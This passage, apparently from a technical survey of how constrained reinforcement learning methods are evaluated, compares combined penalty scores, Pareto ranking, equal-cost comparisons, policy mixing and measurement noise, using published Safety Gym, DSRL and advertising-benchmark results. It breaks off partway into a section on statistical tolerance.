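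Ray and colleagues normalised return and violation by the results of unconstrained PPO, but they didn't combine the two numbers. Subtracting β times the normalised violation from the normalised return, both averaged over all 18 tasks, gives these scores:

| Algorithm | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (unconstrained) | 0.53 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| PPO (unconstrained) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
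| CPO | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Each column has a different winner. TRPO and CPO tie where the difference in their returns equals β times the difference in their violations:

β = (1.094 − 0.784)/(1.132 − 0.593) ≈ 0.58.

CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian tie at

β = (0.784 − 0.331)/(0.593 − 0.018) ≈ 0.79.

Unconstrained TRPO therefore ranks first when β is below about 0.58, CPO from there to about 0.79, and TRPO-Lagrangian above that. An evaluator who chose 0.5, 0.7 or 1 as a reasonable round number would also have determined which method ranked first.

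The switch points also depend on the choice of tasks. Ray and colleagues report averages for several subsets of the benchmark, and the same calculation gives the following winners.

| Tasks | Low β | Middle β | High β |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | TRPO, up to 0.58 | CPO, up to 0.79 | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Level 1 (fewer hazards) | TRPO, up to 0.39 | CPO, up to 0.60 | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Level 2 (more hazards) | TRPO, up to 0.72 | CPO, up to 1.13 | TRPO-Lagrangian |
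| Point robot | TRPO, up to 0.69 | CPO, up to 1.30 | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Car robot | TRPO, up to 0.66 | CPO, up to 1.18 | PPO-Lagrangian |
| Doggo robot | PPO, up to 0.96 | none | TRPO-Lagrangian |

At β = 1, CPO scores highest on the Point and Car tasks, but TRPO-Lagrangian scores highest overall because of the Doggo tasks, where it scores 0.04 and CPO scores −0.51. TRPO-Lagrangian learned almost nothing on the Doggo tasks, reaching only 5 percent of PPO's return. Its overall lead therefore comes largely from staying within budget on tasks that none of the constrained methods could do safely.

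A β in these averaged units is not a shadow price. On a single task, a normalised β corresponds to

β × J_R,PPO / (J_C,PPO − d)

units of return per unit of cost. Suppose that PPO returns 20 on each of two tasks, with a cost of 65 on one and 225 on the other, and that the budget is 25. At β = 1, the evaluator deducts 20/40 = 0.5 units of return per unit of excess cost on the first task and 20/200 = 0.1 on the second. If the shadow price is 0.3 on both, the same β deters violations on the first task and makes them profitable on the second. Deterring them on both would take a β of at least 3, five times what the first task needs. The switch points 0.58 and 0.79 are break-even rates between particular algorithms, like the 2/3 between A and B, and say nothing about the slope of any frontier.

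The normalisation uses a fixed reference, so adding a sixth algorithm would not change the other five scores. But the reference is itself a trained PPO agent, so rerunning PPO with better settings would change every score.

### A penalty of 1,000

In *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) use the penalised return to evaluate MetaL, a Lagrangian method that adjusts the multiplier's step size during training. They focus on soft constraints, such as a limit on energy use, where a violation is undesirable but not catastrophic. They set the penalty, κ, to 1,000 because the highest possible return on each of their tasks is also 1,000, and they say this weighs performance and constraint satisfaction equally.

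That description depends on the scale of the cost. Their violations are fractions of 1, so β = 1,000 deducts a few hundred points. If they had measured the same cost on a scale from 0 to 100, the same β would have deducted tens of thousands.

They tested simulated cart-pole, walker, quadruped and humanoid tasks with a range of budgets, using eight seeds. The main averages are:

| Method | Return | Violation | Penalised return |
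|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG (unconstrained) | 927.66 | 0.49 | 432.70 |
| MetaL | 921.16 | 0.24 | 677.93 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.1 | 906.76 | 0.27 | 641.41 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 684.30 | 0.17 | 511.70 |
| RC-D4PG (ordinary Lagrangian) | 648.42 | 0.17 | 478.60 |

Because the table lists return and violation separately, readers can try other values of β. MetaL scores highest for any β from about 26 to about 3,350. Unconstrained D4PG scores highest below that range, the fixed penalty of 1 scores highest between about 3,350 and 12,900, and RC-D4PG scores highest above that. The top method changes only if readers value a unit of violation at about a fortieth or less of what Calian and colleagues chose, or at more than three times as much. MetaL's top ranking is therefore much less sensitive to β than any top ranking in the Safety Gym results.

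However, the average mixes tasks whose constraint can be satisfied with tasks where Calian and colleagues deliberately made it impossible to satisfy, to imitate a designer who sets the budget wrongly. No feasible policy exists on the impossible tasks, so V(d) and the shadow price are undefined, the condition on β does not apply, and a hard cut-off would reject every method. On the tasks with the mildest conditions, where the budget was achievable, MetaL did about as well as RC-D4PG. MetaL's lead in the average probably comes mostly from the impossible tasks, where RC-D4PG kept pushing its cost down and its return collapsed. The lead is useful evidence about what happens when a budget is wrong, but weak evidence that MetaL handles a sensible budget better.

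### Scores that multiply

A different approach is to scale the return down by the size of the overspend. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, propose SEditor, in which one policy suggests actions that earn reward and a second policy edits them to be safe. They score it with the safety-weighted utility. For episodes of equal length, it is

min(1, d/J_C) × J_R/J_R,SAC,

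where J_R,SAC is the return of SAC, an unconstrained algorithm. They also allow the success rate to stand in for return. A method that spends twice its budget loses half its score.

This score needs no β, and it often prevents violating policies from outscoring the best feasible policy. Suppose that some policy has zero cost and a return of at least zero, as a robot that stands still might. An operator could run any violating policy, with return R and cost c, in a random share d/c of episodes and the zero-cost policy in the rest. The average cost would be exactly the limit d, and the average return would be at least R × d/c, which is the violating policy's score before normalisation. The best feasible policy returns at least as much as this mixture, so the violating policy can't outscore it.

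The protection disappears when even the safest policy has a high cost. Suppose the safest policy has a cost of 20 and a return of 0, and each extra unit of cost adds one unit of return. At a budget of 25, the best feasible policy returns 5. A policy with a cost of 30 returns 10 and scores 10 × 25/30 ≈ 8.3, so it ranks higher despite exceeding the budget. Close to the budget, multiplying by d/J_C has about the same effect as penalising violations with a coefficient β = J_R/d, which is 0.2 here, far below the shadow price of 1.

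Multiplication also requires positive returns, as Yu and colleagues note. In OmniSafe's results on CarGoal1, P3O returned −1.10 at a cost of 50.58, about twice the limit of 25. Multiplying the return by 25/50.58 raises it to −0.54, so exceeding the cost limit improves the agent's score.

Even among positive returns, the ranking can change when a designer adds a constant to the reward. In the opening example, B scores 22 × 25/27 ≈ 20.4 and narrowly beats A, which scores 20. If every step of a 1,000-step episode added a fixed reward of 0.1, both returns would rise by 100 and A would win with 120 to B's 113, although neither agent's behaviour would have changed. Such a shift does not affect the ranking by penalised return. Rescaling the reward can change that ranking, but not the ranking by the multiplicative score.

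Yu and colleagues allowed one violation per 2,000 steps, a fiftieth of the rate in the original Safety Gym experiments. Over 12 Safety Gym tasks and two car-racing tasks, with nine seeds each, SEditor had an average score of 1.10. A Lagrangian version of SAC with a doubled policy network averaged 0.67, FOCOPS 0.11, PPO-Lagrangian 0.04 and unconstrained SAC 0.03.

Much of the spread in scores comes from the tight limit. On PointPush1, SAC scored 0.05. Its return ratio is 1 by definition, so its violation rate must have been about 20 times the limit, or 1 percent of steps. Under the original limit of 2.5 percent, the same agent would have scored 1.

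An average above 1 is possible because only the safety factor is capped. SEditor scored 1.78 on PointPush2 because it earned a higher return than SAC trained without constraints. Every method's score on a task is divided by the same SAC result, so a weak SAC result doesn't change the ranking on that task, but it does give the task more weight in the overall average. Capping each of SEditor's scores at 1 would lower its average to about 0.95, still well above 0.67.

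### Choosing an exponent

Benchmarks for automated advertising use a steeper version of the same idea. In *AuctionNet* (2024), an agent bids for advertising slots on behalf of an advertiser, who sets a maximum cost per action (CPA), meaning the amount spent per unit of value obtained. The agent can't overspend its total budget, because the simulator ignores bids that would exceed it, but it can exceed the CPA target. Its score is

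value × min(1, (target CPA / actual CPA)^k),

where k is typically 3. *Generative Auto-Bidding with Value-Guided Explorations* (2025) uses the same formula with an exponent of 2 and presents the penalty as something to adapt to an advertiser's objectives.

Choosing the exponent k is another way of choosing β. An agent whose CPA is 10 percent over target needs 33 percent more value to match the score of an agent on target when k = 3, and 21 percent more when k = 2. With an exponent of 1, B leads A by 20.4 to 20. An exponent of 2 lowers B's score to 18.9, and an exponent of 3 lowers it to 17.5.

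Even k = 3 can reward a violation in the bidding task, because value appears in the CPA as well as in the score. Suppose that an agent spends 1,000 to obtain a value of 100, exactly on a CPA target of 10, and could spend another 100 to obtain 8 more. Its CPA would rise to about 10.19, over the target, but its score would rise too:

108 × (10/10.19)³ ≈ 102.

For small changes, exceeding the target raises the score whenever 1 percent more spending increases value by more than k/(k + 1) percent. This threshold is 0.67 percent for k = 2 and 0.75 percent for k = 3. A higher exponent narrows the range in which violations raise the score, but no finite exponent eliminates it.

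### Pareto efficiency first, then a weighted score

Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, avoid choosing a single weight. They built nine environments from industrial planning problems, such as running power generators, scheduling maintenance and managing inventory, and compared eight algorithms from OmniSafe. They defined cost as the sum of penalties for breaking operating rules and set a budget of 25.

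They first identify the Pareto-efficient algorithms in each environment, meaning those that no other algorithm beats on both reward and cost. They then rescale reward and cost to run from 0 to 1 within the environment and compute

S_α = αR − (1 − α)C

for 101 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. The best-performing algorithm is the one that has the highest score over the largest part of that range.

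Across the eight environments in their main comparison, TRPO-Lagrangian was Pareto-efficient in seven and best-performing in three, more than any other algorithm. It also met the budget most often, in five. But algorithms that met the budget more often weren't always Pareto-efficient or best-performing more often. CPO met it in four environments, the second-highest count, but was Pareto-efficient in only one and never best-performing. SAC-Lagrangian met it in only two, yet was Pareto-efficient in four and best-performing in two. In three of the eight environments, no algorithm came within 35 percent of the optimal reward while keeping its cost below 25.

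The Pareto step is the most robust part of this procedure. It needs no weight, it doesn't depend on units, and a new method can remove another from the list only by beating it on both return and violation. But it often leaves several methods unranked. For example, A, B and C are all Pareto-efficient, and so were five of the eight algorithms in one SafeOR-Gym environment.

The weighted score is more fragile. Ramanujam and colleagues warn that normalising may shrink large differences in violations, so that a high-reward method wins over a wider range of α. In the opening example, if return and cost are each scaled so that the lowest value among the methods becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, B has a normalised return and cost of 1, and C has 0 for both. B wins when α is above 0.5, and C wins when it is below. A is the best method under a hard limit, but it never wins here, just as it never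 won under a fixed penalty earlier.

A fourth method with a return of 15 and a cost of 87 would be worse than A, B and C on both counts, so the Pareto step would remove it. If the evaluator still included it when normalising, the normalised costs of B and C would be 0.2 apart instead of 1. B would then win for every α above about 0.22, and its share of the range would grow from half to 78 percent.

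*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for fast safe reinforcement learning, measures learning speed in a way that similarly depends on which methods are compared, because it divides by the best final reward on each task. The paper states that the result is a relative score within the compared set.

Ramanujam and colleagues already have a better reference for return. In their environments without randomness, the optimisation solver Gurobi can find the highest reward that satisfies every constraint. Dividing return by this optimum would give a scale that doesn't depend on which algorithms are tested. Cost would still need a fixed scale, and the budget could serve as one.

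### Credit for unused budget

The weighted score in SafeOR-Gym counts all cost, not just cost above the budget of 25, so it rewards reducing cost even below the budget, as a fixed penalty does. In the three-method example, C scores highest over half the range of α, with a cost 13 units below the budget.

The cap in the safety-weighted utility prevents this. Yu and colleagues included it because they care about the violation rate only when it is above the target. Without the cap, C would score 17 × 25/12 ≈ 35, compared with about 20 for A and B. A robot that barely moved could score even higher, because the ratio d/J_C grows without limit as cost approaches zero.

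By contrast, *PlatformBid* (2026), another advertising benchmark, reports a qualified rate, which is the share of advertisers whose actual CPA is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the target. An advertiser at 0.7 fails, just as one at 1.3 does. Advertisers normally want a low CPA, so this measure makes more sense as a test of how accurately the algorithm hits its target. *PlatformBid* also reports an exceed rate, the share of advertisers above their target by any amount, so an advertiser at 1.1 is qualified under the first measure but counts as a violation under the second. The benchmark has a combined score as well, but it reports the separate measures beside it, so readers can see whether a high score came from more conversions or from fewer broken targets.

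## Comparing methods at the same cost

A combined score penalizes a method for its extra cost at a rate the evaluator must choose. The evaluator can avoid this choice by bringing the methods to the same cost and comparing only their returns. The ways of doing this differ in how much extra training they need and what they assume.

### Retuning the training budget

The most direct way to compare methods at the same cost is to tune the training budget. The evaluator trains a method with a budget of 25 and measures the cost of the resulting policy. If the cost is 31, they train again with a lower budget, and repeat until the measured cost is close to 25. They do the same for every other method and then compare returns.

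Retuning a method's training budget to reach a target cost works only if the method's cost responds to its budget. On PointGoal1, the gradient update to the multiplier had a cost of 9.06 with a budget of 10 and 25.52 with a budget of 25, a rise of about 1.1 per unit of budget. A training budget of about 24.5 should therefore bring its cost to 25. PID's cost was 27.47 and 30.84 at the same two budgets, a rise of only 0.22 per unit. As a rough estimate from that trend, PID would need a training budget of about −1 to reach a cost of 25. No method can meet a negative budget, so the evaluator would have to change PID's gains instead. BC-All has no budget setting, so it can't be retuned this way.

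The search also takes a lot of computation. Five attempts with 10 seeds each require 50 training runs per method and task, which would take about three days on a 16-core processor at the speed of the PointGoal1 study.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) retuned a safety threshold instead of a budget. A dead end is a state from which no action can prevent a violation, such as when a car is too close to an obstacle to brake in time. The paper's method, DEA-RRL, has a task policy that pursues reward and a recovery policy that only avoids danger. A critic estimates the risk of each action the task policy proposes, and the recovery policy takes over if the estimate reaches the threshold.

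Recovery RL, an older method, works the same way, except that its critic assumes the task policy will stay in control after the action, whereas DEA-RRL's critic assumes the recovery policy will take over. Recovery RL therefore treats many recoverable situations as dangerous, and the same threshold means something different in each method. Zhang and colleagues gave each method its own threshold, chosen to make the methods similarly safe after training. They ended each episode at the first violation, so a method's violation rate is the share of its test episodes that ended in one. The table also includes WCSAC, a Lagrangian method that penalises the average of the worst outcomes.

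| Method | PointGoal1: return | PointGoal1: violation rate | CarGoal1: return | CarGoal1: violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | 7.8 | 5.5% | 18.7 | 3.5% |
| Recovery RL | 1.2 | 7.8% | 1.8 | 4.3% |
| DEA-RRL | 14.1 | 3.5% | 15.4 | 9.1% |

The violation rates are still far from equal. On PointGoal1 this doesn't undermine the conclusion, because DEA-RRL had both the highest return and the lowest violation rate. On CarGoal1, WCSAC beat DEA-RRL on both measures. DEA-RRL's return there was 13.6 higher than Recovery RL's, but its violation rate was more than twice as high, so a fair comparison of these two methods needed matched violation rates, which the evaluator didn't have.

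Retuning methods to the same cost shows which one optimises better, but hides which one can hit a stated budget. If an evaluator managed to get PID to a cost of 25, the results table would show the 25 but not how far they had to change its settings. Listing the training budget beside each measured cost would keep that information.

### Comparing whole curves

An evaluator can train each method at several budgets, plot return against measured cost, and compare the curves. This requires no search and also shows whether a method that leads at a low cost falls behind at a higher one.

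DSRL tests methods at three budgets, which Liu, Guo and colleagues call constraint-variation evaluation. They use 20 evaluation episodes and three random seeds. With three seeds, a method that needs retraining for each budget takes nine training runs per task, or 342 for all 38 tasks. They liken the averages over the three budgets to the area under a curve, a common summary of how a classifier performs across all its thresholds.

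The likeness is loose, because DSRL averages over the budgets the evaluator requested, not the costs the methods incurred. Suppose two methods lie exactly on the invented frontier from earlier, and the evaluator requests budgets of 20, 40 and 80. The first method has costs of 20, 40 and 40, and its average return is 22.7. The second has costs of 30, 38 and 40, and its average return is 23.6. The second still counts as safe, because its average ratio of cost to budget is 0.98. It looks better because it exceeded the tightest budget, although neither method is the better optimiser.

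Plotting against measured cost avoids this. If a method has a return of R₁ at cost C₁ and R₂ at cost C₂, a straight line between the two points gives an estimate at any cost c in between:

R(c) = R₁ + (R₂ − R₁)(c − C₁)/(C₂ − C₁).

For the gradient update on PointGoal1, the estimate at a cost of 25 is 22.3. Both of PID's costs were above 25, so its estimate of 20.6 comes from extending its line past the lower-cost point, as in the earlier adjustment by its slope. The two methods' cost ranges don't overlap, since the gradient update's highest cost was 25.52 and PID's lowest was 27.47. Testing more budgets would probably have produced an overlap.

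Extending a line beyond the data is normally risky, but here we can predict the direction of the error if both curves are concave. A concave curve lies on or above the straight line between two of its points, and on or below that line's extension. The gradient update's 22.3, estimated between two points, is then exact or too low, and PID's 20.6, estimated from an extension, is exact or too high, so the true gap is at least 1.7. Noise in the four averages could still make the gap smaller, and curves through trained agents are not always concave, as HopperVelocity showed.

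When two curves cross, neither method is better at every cost. Evaluators who want one number for each method can use the area under its curve. Here are two more invented methods.

| Method | Return at cost 10 | Return at cost 25 | Return at cost 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 12 | 20 | 22 |
| G | 8 | 21 | 25 |

The hypervolume is the area of the region that a method's results dominate. This region contains every combination of cost and return that is no better than one of the method's results on either measure. The evaluator closes it off at a maximum cost and a minimum return. With a maximum cost of 50 and a minimum return of 0, the areas are

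F: 12 × 15 + 20 × 15 + 22 × 10 = 700

G: 8 × 15 + 21 × 15 + 25 × 10 = 685.

F wins, but if the evaluator moves the maximum cost to 60, F has 920 and G has 935, so G wins although neither method has changed. An operator with a limit of 25 would prefer G in either case. Another training run can raise a method's hypervolume but never lower it, so a fair comparison also needs the same number of runs for each method. Averaging the return over a narrow range of costs around the real limit is less sensitive to the choice of end point and more relevant to anyone who has such a limit.

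### One policy for every budget

Producing a curve takes a lot of compute, mainly because most methods need retraining for each budget. Some methods take the budget as an input, so a single training run can produce the whole curve.

For example, CDT, one of the methods in DSRL's results, trains on data that label each recorded step with the reward and cost still to come in that episode. A neural network learns to predict the recorded action from these labels and the recent history. To use the trained policy, an operator enters a target return and a target cost, and the program subtracts each observed reward and cost from these targets as the episode proceeds. Entering a different target cost changes the behaviour without retraining.

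Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend CDT. Their method, RCDT, gives more weight to recorded episodes with high return and low cost, and adds a penalty on predicted cost that rises and falls like a Lagrange multiplier. They trained one RCDT policy per dataset and tested it at the three DSRL budgets. Six of the comparison methods used a separate policy for each budget, which should be an advantage because each policy had only one budget to handle.

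On the 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, RCDT had an average return of 0.59 and an average cost of 0.95 times the budget. TraC, which imitates desirable recorded episodes and avoids undesirable ones, had a return of 0.46 and a cost of 0.93 times the budget. It was the only retrained rival whose average cost was below the budget. Splitting the averages by type of task shows that the two methods weren't compared at equal cost, even though their overall average costs are close.

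| Tasks | RCDT: return | RCDT: cost ratio | TraC: return | TraC: cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 navigation tasks | 0.49 | 1.24 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 5 speed-limit tasks | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 1.38 |

On every one of the 12 navigation tasks, RCDT had both a higher return and a higher cost than TraC, so these results don't show which is the better optimiser there. On the speed-limit tasks, RCDT did better on both measures, with a higher average return and a much lower average cost. The two methods' average costs across the whole benchmark are almost equal only because TraC's large violations on two speed-limit tasks offset its low costs elsewhere. Costs therefore have to match on each task, not just on average. An evaluator could easily arrange this by lowering RCDT's target cost on each task until its measured cost equals TraC's.

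The source of the baseline results also matters. Bai and colleagues ran some baselines themselves and took other results from earlier papers. On PointGoal1, their rerun of CDT had a return of 0.62 and a cost of 0.78 times the budget. In DSRL's original results, at the same three budgets, CDT had a return of 0.69 and a cost of 1.12 times the budget, so it met the limit in the rerun but not in the original.

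A policy that takes a target cost may also miss it. Bai and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, a CDT policy's average return falls short of its target by at most a constant times

ε(1/α + 2)H².

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, ε is an upper limit on the chance that a step has an unpredictable outcome, and α is a lower limit on the probability that a recorded episode has exactly the requested return and cost. If α falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the factor in brackets rises from 12 to 102. A request for a high return at a low cost is likely to have a small α, because few recorded episodes achieve both. With 1,000 steps, H² is a million, so the bound is informative only when the environment is almost perfectly predictable.

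The theorem has a similar inequality for cost, but as stated it limits how far the cost can fall below its target, while safety requires a limit on how far the cost can rise above it. Evaluators should therefore plot these policies at their measured costs, as they would any other policy.

Brahmanage and Kumar's method, BCRL, handles the budget differently. It first ignores reward and learns the lowest future cost achievable after each action. During an episode, it keeps a running budget and aims to choose only actions whose lowest future cost fits within that budget. Training uses many randomly drawn budgets so that one policy learns to act under all of them.

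BCRL's running budget can rise after an unlucky transition, which is legitimate when the constraint applies to the average cost. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that 12 units remain and that an action has no immediate cost. It leads with equal probability to a state where the lowest future cost is 4 or to one where it is 16. The average is 10, so the action is within budget, with a slack of 2. BCRL adds this slack to the lowest future cost of whichever state follows, so the new budget is 6 in the better state and 18 in the worse one. Carrying over the 12 unchanged would leave no permissible action in the worse state.

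Brahmanage and Kumar also made a rare comparison with the true frontier by testing BCRL in a small grid world, where linear programming finds the best feasible policy exactly. BCRL met the budget with only a small loss of return, and the loss disappeared as the agent's movements became more predictable.

The main DSRL table compares BCRL only with other methods that adapt to the budget. On the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, BCRL had an average return of 0.38 at an average cost of 0.57 times the budget, slightly better on both measures than CAPS, which had 0.36 and 0.76. CDT had a higher average return of 0.54, but its cost was almost twice BCRL's, and we can't tell from the averages whether that accounts for the whole difference in return.

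### Mixing policies

An evaluator can also reach a common cost without any more training, by mixing policies that already exist. Before each episode, a random draw selects the method's own policy with probability p and a safer partner policy otherwise. If the method's policy has return R and cost C, and the partner has return R_s and cost C_s, the average cost equals d when

p = (d − C_s)/(C − C_s),

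and the average return is then pR + (1 − p)R_s.

The three PointGoal1 policies trained for a budget of 25 all exceeded it, so the partner has to come from somewhere else. The gradient update's policy for a budget of 10 is suitable, with a return of 6.62 at a cost of 9.06. For PID,

p = (25 − 9.06)/(30.84 − 9.06) ≈ 0.73,

and the return of the mixture is 0.73 × 24.73 + 0.27 × 6.62 ≈ 19.9. The same calculation for all three gives:

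| Multiplier | Original return | Original cost | p | Return at cost 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 23.80 | 25.48 | 0.97 | 23.3 |
| Gradient update | 22.83 | 25.52 | 0.97 | 22.3 |
| PID | 24.73 | 30.84 | 0.73 | 19.9 |

PID drops from first place to last. The other two hardly change because they were already almost on budget. PID's 19.9 is close to the 20.6 from extending its curve, although the two calculations use different data and assumptions.

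The result depends on the partner. A weak partner hurts PID most because PID uses it in 27 percent of episodes, compared with 3 percent for the other methods. If the partner had the same cost of 9.06, PID would match the gradient update with a partner return of 17 and the fixed multiplier with a partner return of about 21. No method in the study is known to have achieved such returns at so low a cost.

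Even an excellent partner policy can put a method that exceeds the cost limit at a disadvantage. On the invented frontier, the best policy with a cost of 30 returns 23. Mixing it with the safest policy, which returns 12.5 at a cost of 5, gives 20.9 at a cost of 25. The best return at that cost is 21.5. The mixture falls 0.6 short, even though both of its policies are optimal for their costs, because the frontier is concave and the straight line between the two policies lies below it. If the partner is instead the best policy at a cost of 20, as in the earlier coin toss, the mixture returns the full 21.5. The partner's cost should therefore be just below the limit, and every method should have the same partner.

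A method that left some of its budget unused can also be mixed with a riskier one, as C was with B in the opening example.

All of this applies only to a constraint on expected cost. Suppose every episode of one policy costs 35 and every episode of another costs 15. Running each policy in half the episodes gives an average cost of 25. But the worst tenth of episodes still cost 35 each, as they would if the riskier policy ran every time, so mixing does not help meet a limit on the worst tenth. And if no episode may cost more than 25, no mixture that includes the riskier policy can comply, however small its share.

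Mixing takes little work and needs no estimate of the shadow price when it is used only to score methods. It is much less attractive for deployment, because the robot would run a policy with an average cost of 31 in nearly three quarters of the PID mixture's episodes.

### Undoing the constraint

Machine learning fairness researchers have had the same difficulty comparing methods that meet a constraint only approximately. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) addresses it by removing the constraint from every model before comparing them.

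They study models that make yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether someone's income is above a certain level. The model gives each person a score and predicts "yes" if the score reaches a threshold. The constraint, equalised odds, requires every demographic group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The violation is the largest gap between any two groups in either rate. Here, accuracy corresponds to return and the gap to cost.

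The simplest way to satisfy the constraint is postprocessing. It keeps the scores unchanged and picks a separate threshold for each group to maximise accuracy while keeping the gap between groups within a limit r. Unprocessing is roughly the reverse. It takes a model trained to be fair and picks the group thresholds again with no limit on the gap. The result shows how accurate the underlying scores are when the constraint no longer applies.

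Hundreds of papers had claimed to improve on postprocessing. Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors distorted their comparisons. Evaluators usually applied postprocessing with a fairness gap of exactly zero, while the rival methods met the constraint only approximately and so had an easier task. The methods also started from different base models, so a method could look better only because its base model was more accurate.

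To correct for both, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models in each of 11 scenarios. They used four standard learning algorithms, both alone and combined with five fairness methods where the software allowed it, which gave 20 combinations with 50 random settings each. Ten scenarios came from five prediction tasks based on US census data, each run once with four racial groups and once with two. The other came from a medical survey. The datasets had between 49,000 and 2.3 million records, and the study took about 20,500 processor hours.

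In each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models and selected the most accurate one. They then postprocessed that model to meet a series of limits on the gap, spaced 0.01 apart, and compared it with all 1,000 original models on fresh data. In all 11 scenarios, its accuracy matched or exceeded that of every original model at the same level of violation, within 95 percent confidence intervals.

On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model came from a fairness method rather than from training without a constraint. Cruz and Hardt infer that the fairness method helped by finding more accurate scores, since a model with poor scores would not do well after unprocessing.

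The result may not hold throughout its own field. Theory predicts that postprocessing is close to optimal when the scores are close to the best possible predictions. Cruz and Hardt think this is likely for the tabular data they used, but they did not test images or text, and other researchers have constructed cases in which postprocessing is not optimal. A gap of exactly zero may also require random decisions for some groups, much as meeting a cost budget exactly may require a random policy.

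The same diagnosis applies to constrained reinforcement learning. If a new method built on PPO has a higher return and a higher cost than an old one built on SAC, the difference could come from the base algorithm, the extra cost or the way the method handles its constraint. An evaluator can rule out the first explanation by building every constraint method on the same base algorithm. Some tasks are also too easy to reveal differences between methods. On two of the census tasks with two groups, the most accurate unconstrained model already had a gap below 0.01. A robot task is too easy in the same way if unconstrained PPO already meets the budget.

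Unprocessing itself is harder to transfer. An evaluator can work out the effect of changing a classifier's thresholds from existing data, because the scores and the people scored stay the same. But changing a robot's policy changes the states it visits. An agent trained to avoid hazards may never have learned how to move quickly between them, and its critics predict the results of its current behaviour, not of what it would do without a constraint. An evaluator could set the multiplier to zero and continue training, but that would test the new training as much as the old policy. The closest equivalent is a policy that takes the budget as an input, because the evaluator can enter a very large budget.

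Zhang and colleagues' recovery mechanism is close to postprocessing, since it can be attached to a task policy that never trained with it. They attached it to ordinary SAC agents and compared the results with task policies that had trained with the mechanism. On PointGoal1, the SAC agent alone had a return of 12.6 and a violation rate of 75 percent. With DEA-RRL's mechanism attached, its return was 10.6, with no violations in the tests. With Recovery RL's mechanism, its return was 5.5 and its violation rate was 12 percent. The difference between these last two results comes from the safety mechanisms alone, because the task policy is the same.

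But the task policy trained with DEA-RRL's mechanism returned 14.1, at a violation rate of 3.5 percent. The attached version also had a lower return than the trained one on three of the other four tasks. Zhang and colleagues explain that the corrections change how the environment responds to the agent's actions, so a policy that was optimal without them is no longer optimal. The exception was DoggoGoal1, where the attached version returned 13.3 with almost no violations and the trained version returned 7.0 at a violation rate of 4.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the trained version's low return to slower exploration, because the corrections made it harder for the four-legged robot to discover how to do the task.

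## Measurement noise, tolerance and model selection

Evaluators can compare methods at the same cost only if they know what that cost is. The budget applies to an expected cost, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that finding it exactly would take infinitely many episodes. Evaluators instead average the cost over a few dozen or a few hundred episodes. In the opening example, A's measured cost is 24 and B's is 27, but their true costs could be the reverse.

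### Episodes, seeds and checkpoints

A fixed policy's cost varies between episodes because the starting position, the layout of hazards and the policy's random choices change. Averaging over more episodes reduces the effect of this variation. Training the same algorithm again with a new random seed produces a different policy with a different true cost, and running more episodes of the old policy can't measure that difference. The cost also depends on which checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved during training, the developer uses. In the invented Lagrangian cycle, the saved policy has a cost of 15, 25 or 35, depending on when training stops.

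A plus-or-minus figure in a results table may cover any of these sources of variation. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), on language-model agents that carry out tasks in a computer terminal, evaluates one checkpoint three times and notes that the spread leaves out variation between training runs. Keswani and colleagues give the spread across three training runs, each measured over 20 episodes, so their figure combines variation between runs with variation between episodes. Spoor and colleagues average cost over the last 5 percent of training. On PointGoal1 that is about 1,750 episodes, enough to remove most of the episode noise, but the policy was still changing, so the average covers many checkpoints.

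With S training runs and n episodes per run, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured average and the true one) is

SE = √(σ_seed²/S + σ_episode²/(S·n)).

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of true cost between runs, and σ_episode is the standard deviation of cost between episodes of one policy. Suppose σ_seed is 5 and σ_episode is 30. Three runs of 20 episodes each give a standard error of 4.8. Increasing this to 1,000 episodes per run lowers the standard error only to 2.9, because the sample still contains only three policies. Ten runs of 20 episodes each lower it to 2.6, but the extra training usually takes far more computation than the extra episodes.

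### How many episodes a cost measurement needs

For a single policy, only the episode noise matters, and it can be large. Tetteh and Fleming's example policy has a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten and no cost in the rest, so the standard deviation of its episode cost is 30. With twenty episodes, the standard error is 30/√20 ≈ 6.7, more than a quarter of a budget of 25.

Suppose an evaluator wants to show, with one-sided 95 percent confidence, that a policy measured at 22.5 is truly below 25. The gap of 2.5 must be at least 1.645 standard errors, so

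n = (1.645 × 30/2.5)² ≈ 390 episodes.

Even then, a policy whose true cost is 22.5 passes only half the time, since its measured cost is as likely to be above 22.5 as below. Raising its chance of passing to 80 percent takes about 890 episodes. Offline studies commonly use three runs of 20 episodes, as in DSRL and Keswani et al. Those 60 episodes would give a standard error of 3.9 if they all came from the same policy, and differences between seeds make it larger.

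A policy whose true cost equals the budget of 25 fails a pass-or-fail check about half the time, however many episodes are run, because its measured cost lands above the budget about that often. Skewed costs can shift the odds when episodes are few. With a budget of 10, for example, Tetteh and Fleming's example policy would pass a 20-episode check 68 percent of the time. The problem affects good methods most. A Lagrangian method that does exactly what its designer asked ends at the budget, so whether it passes on any given benchmark task is close to chance.

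### When a significant violation is too small to matter

An evaluator might fail a method only when its cost is significantly above the budget. The PointGoal1 results at a budget of 25 show why this works badly. With ten seeds, the standard error is the standard deviation across seeds divided by √10.

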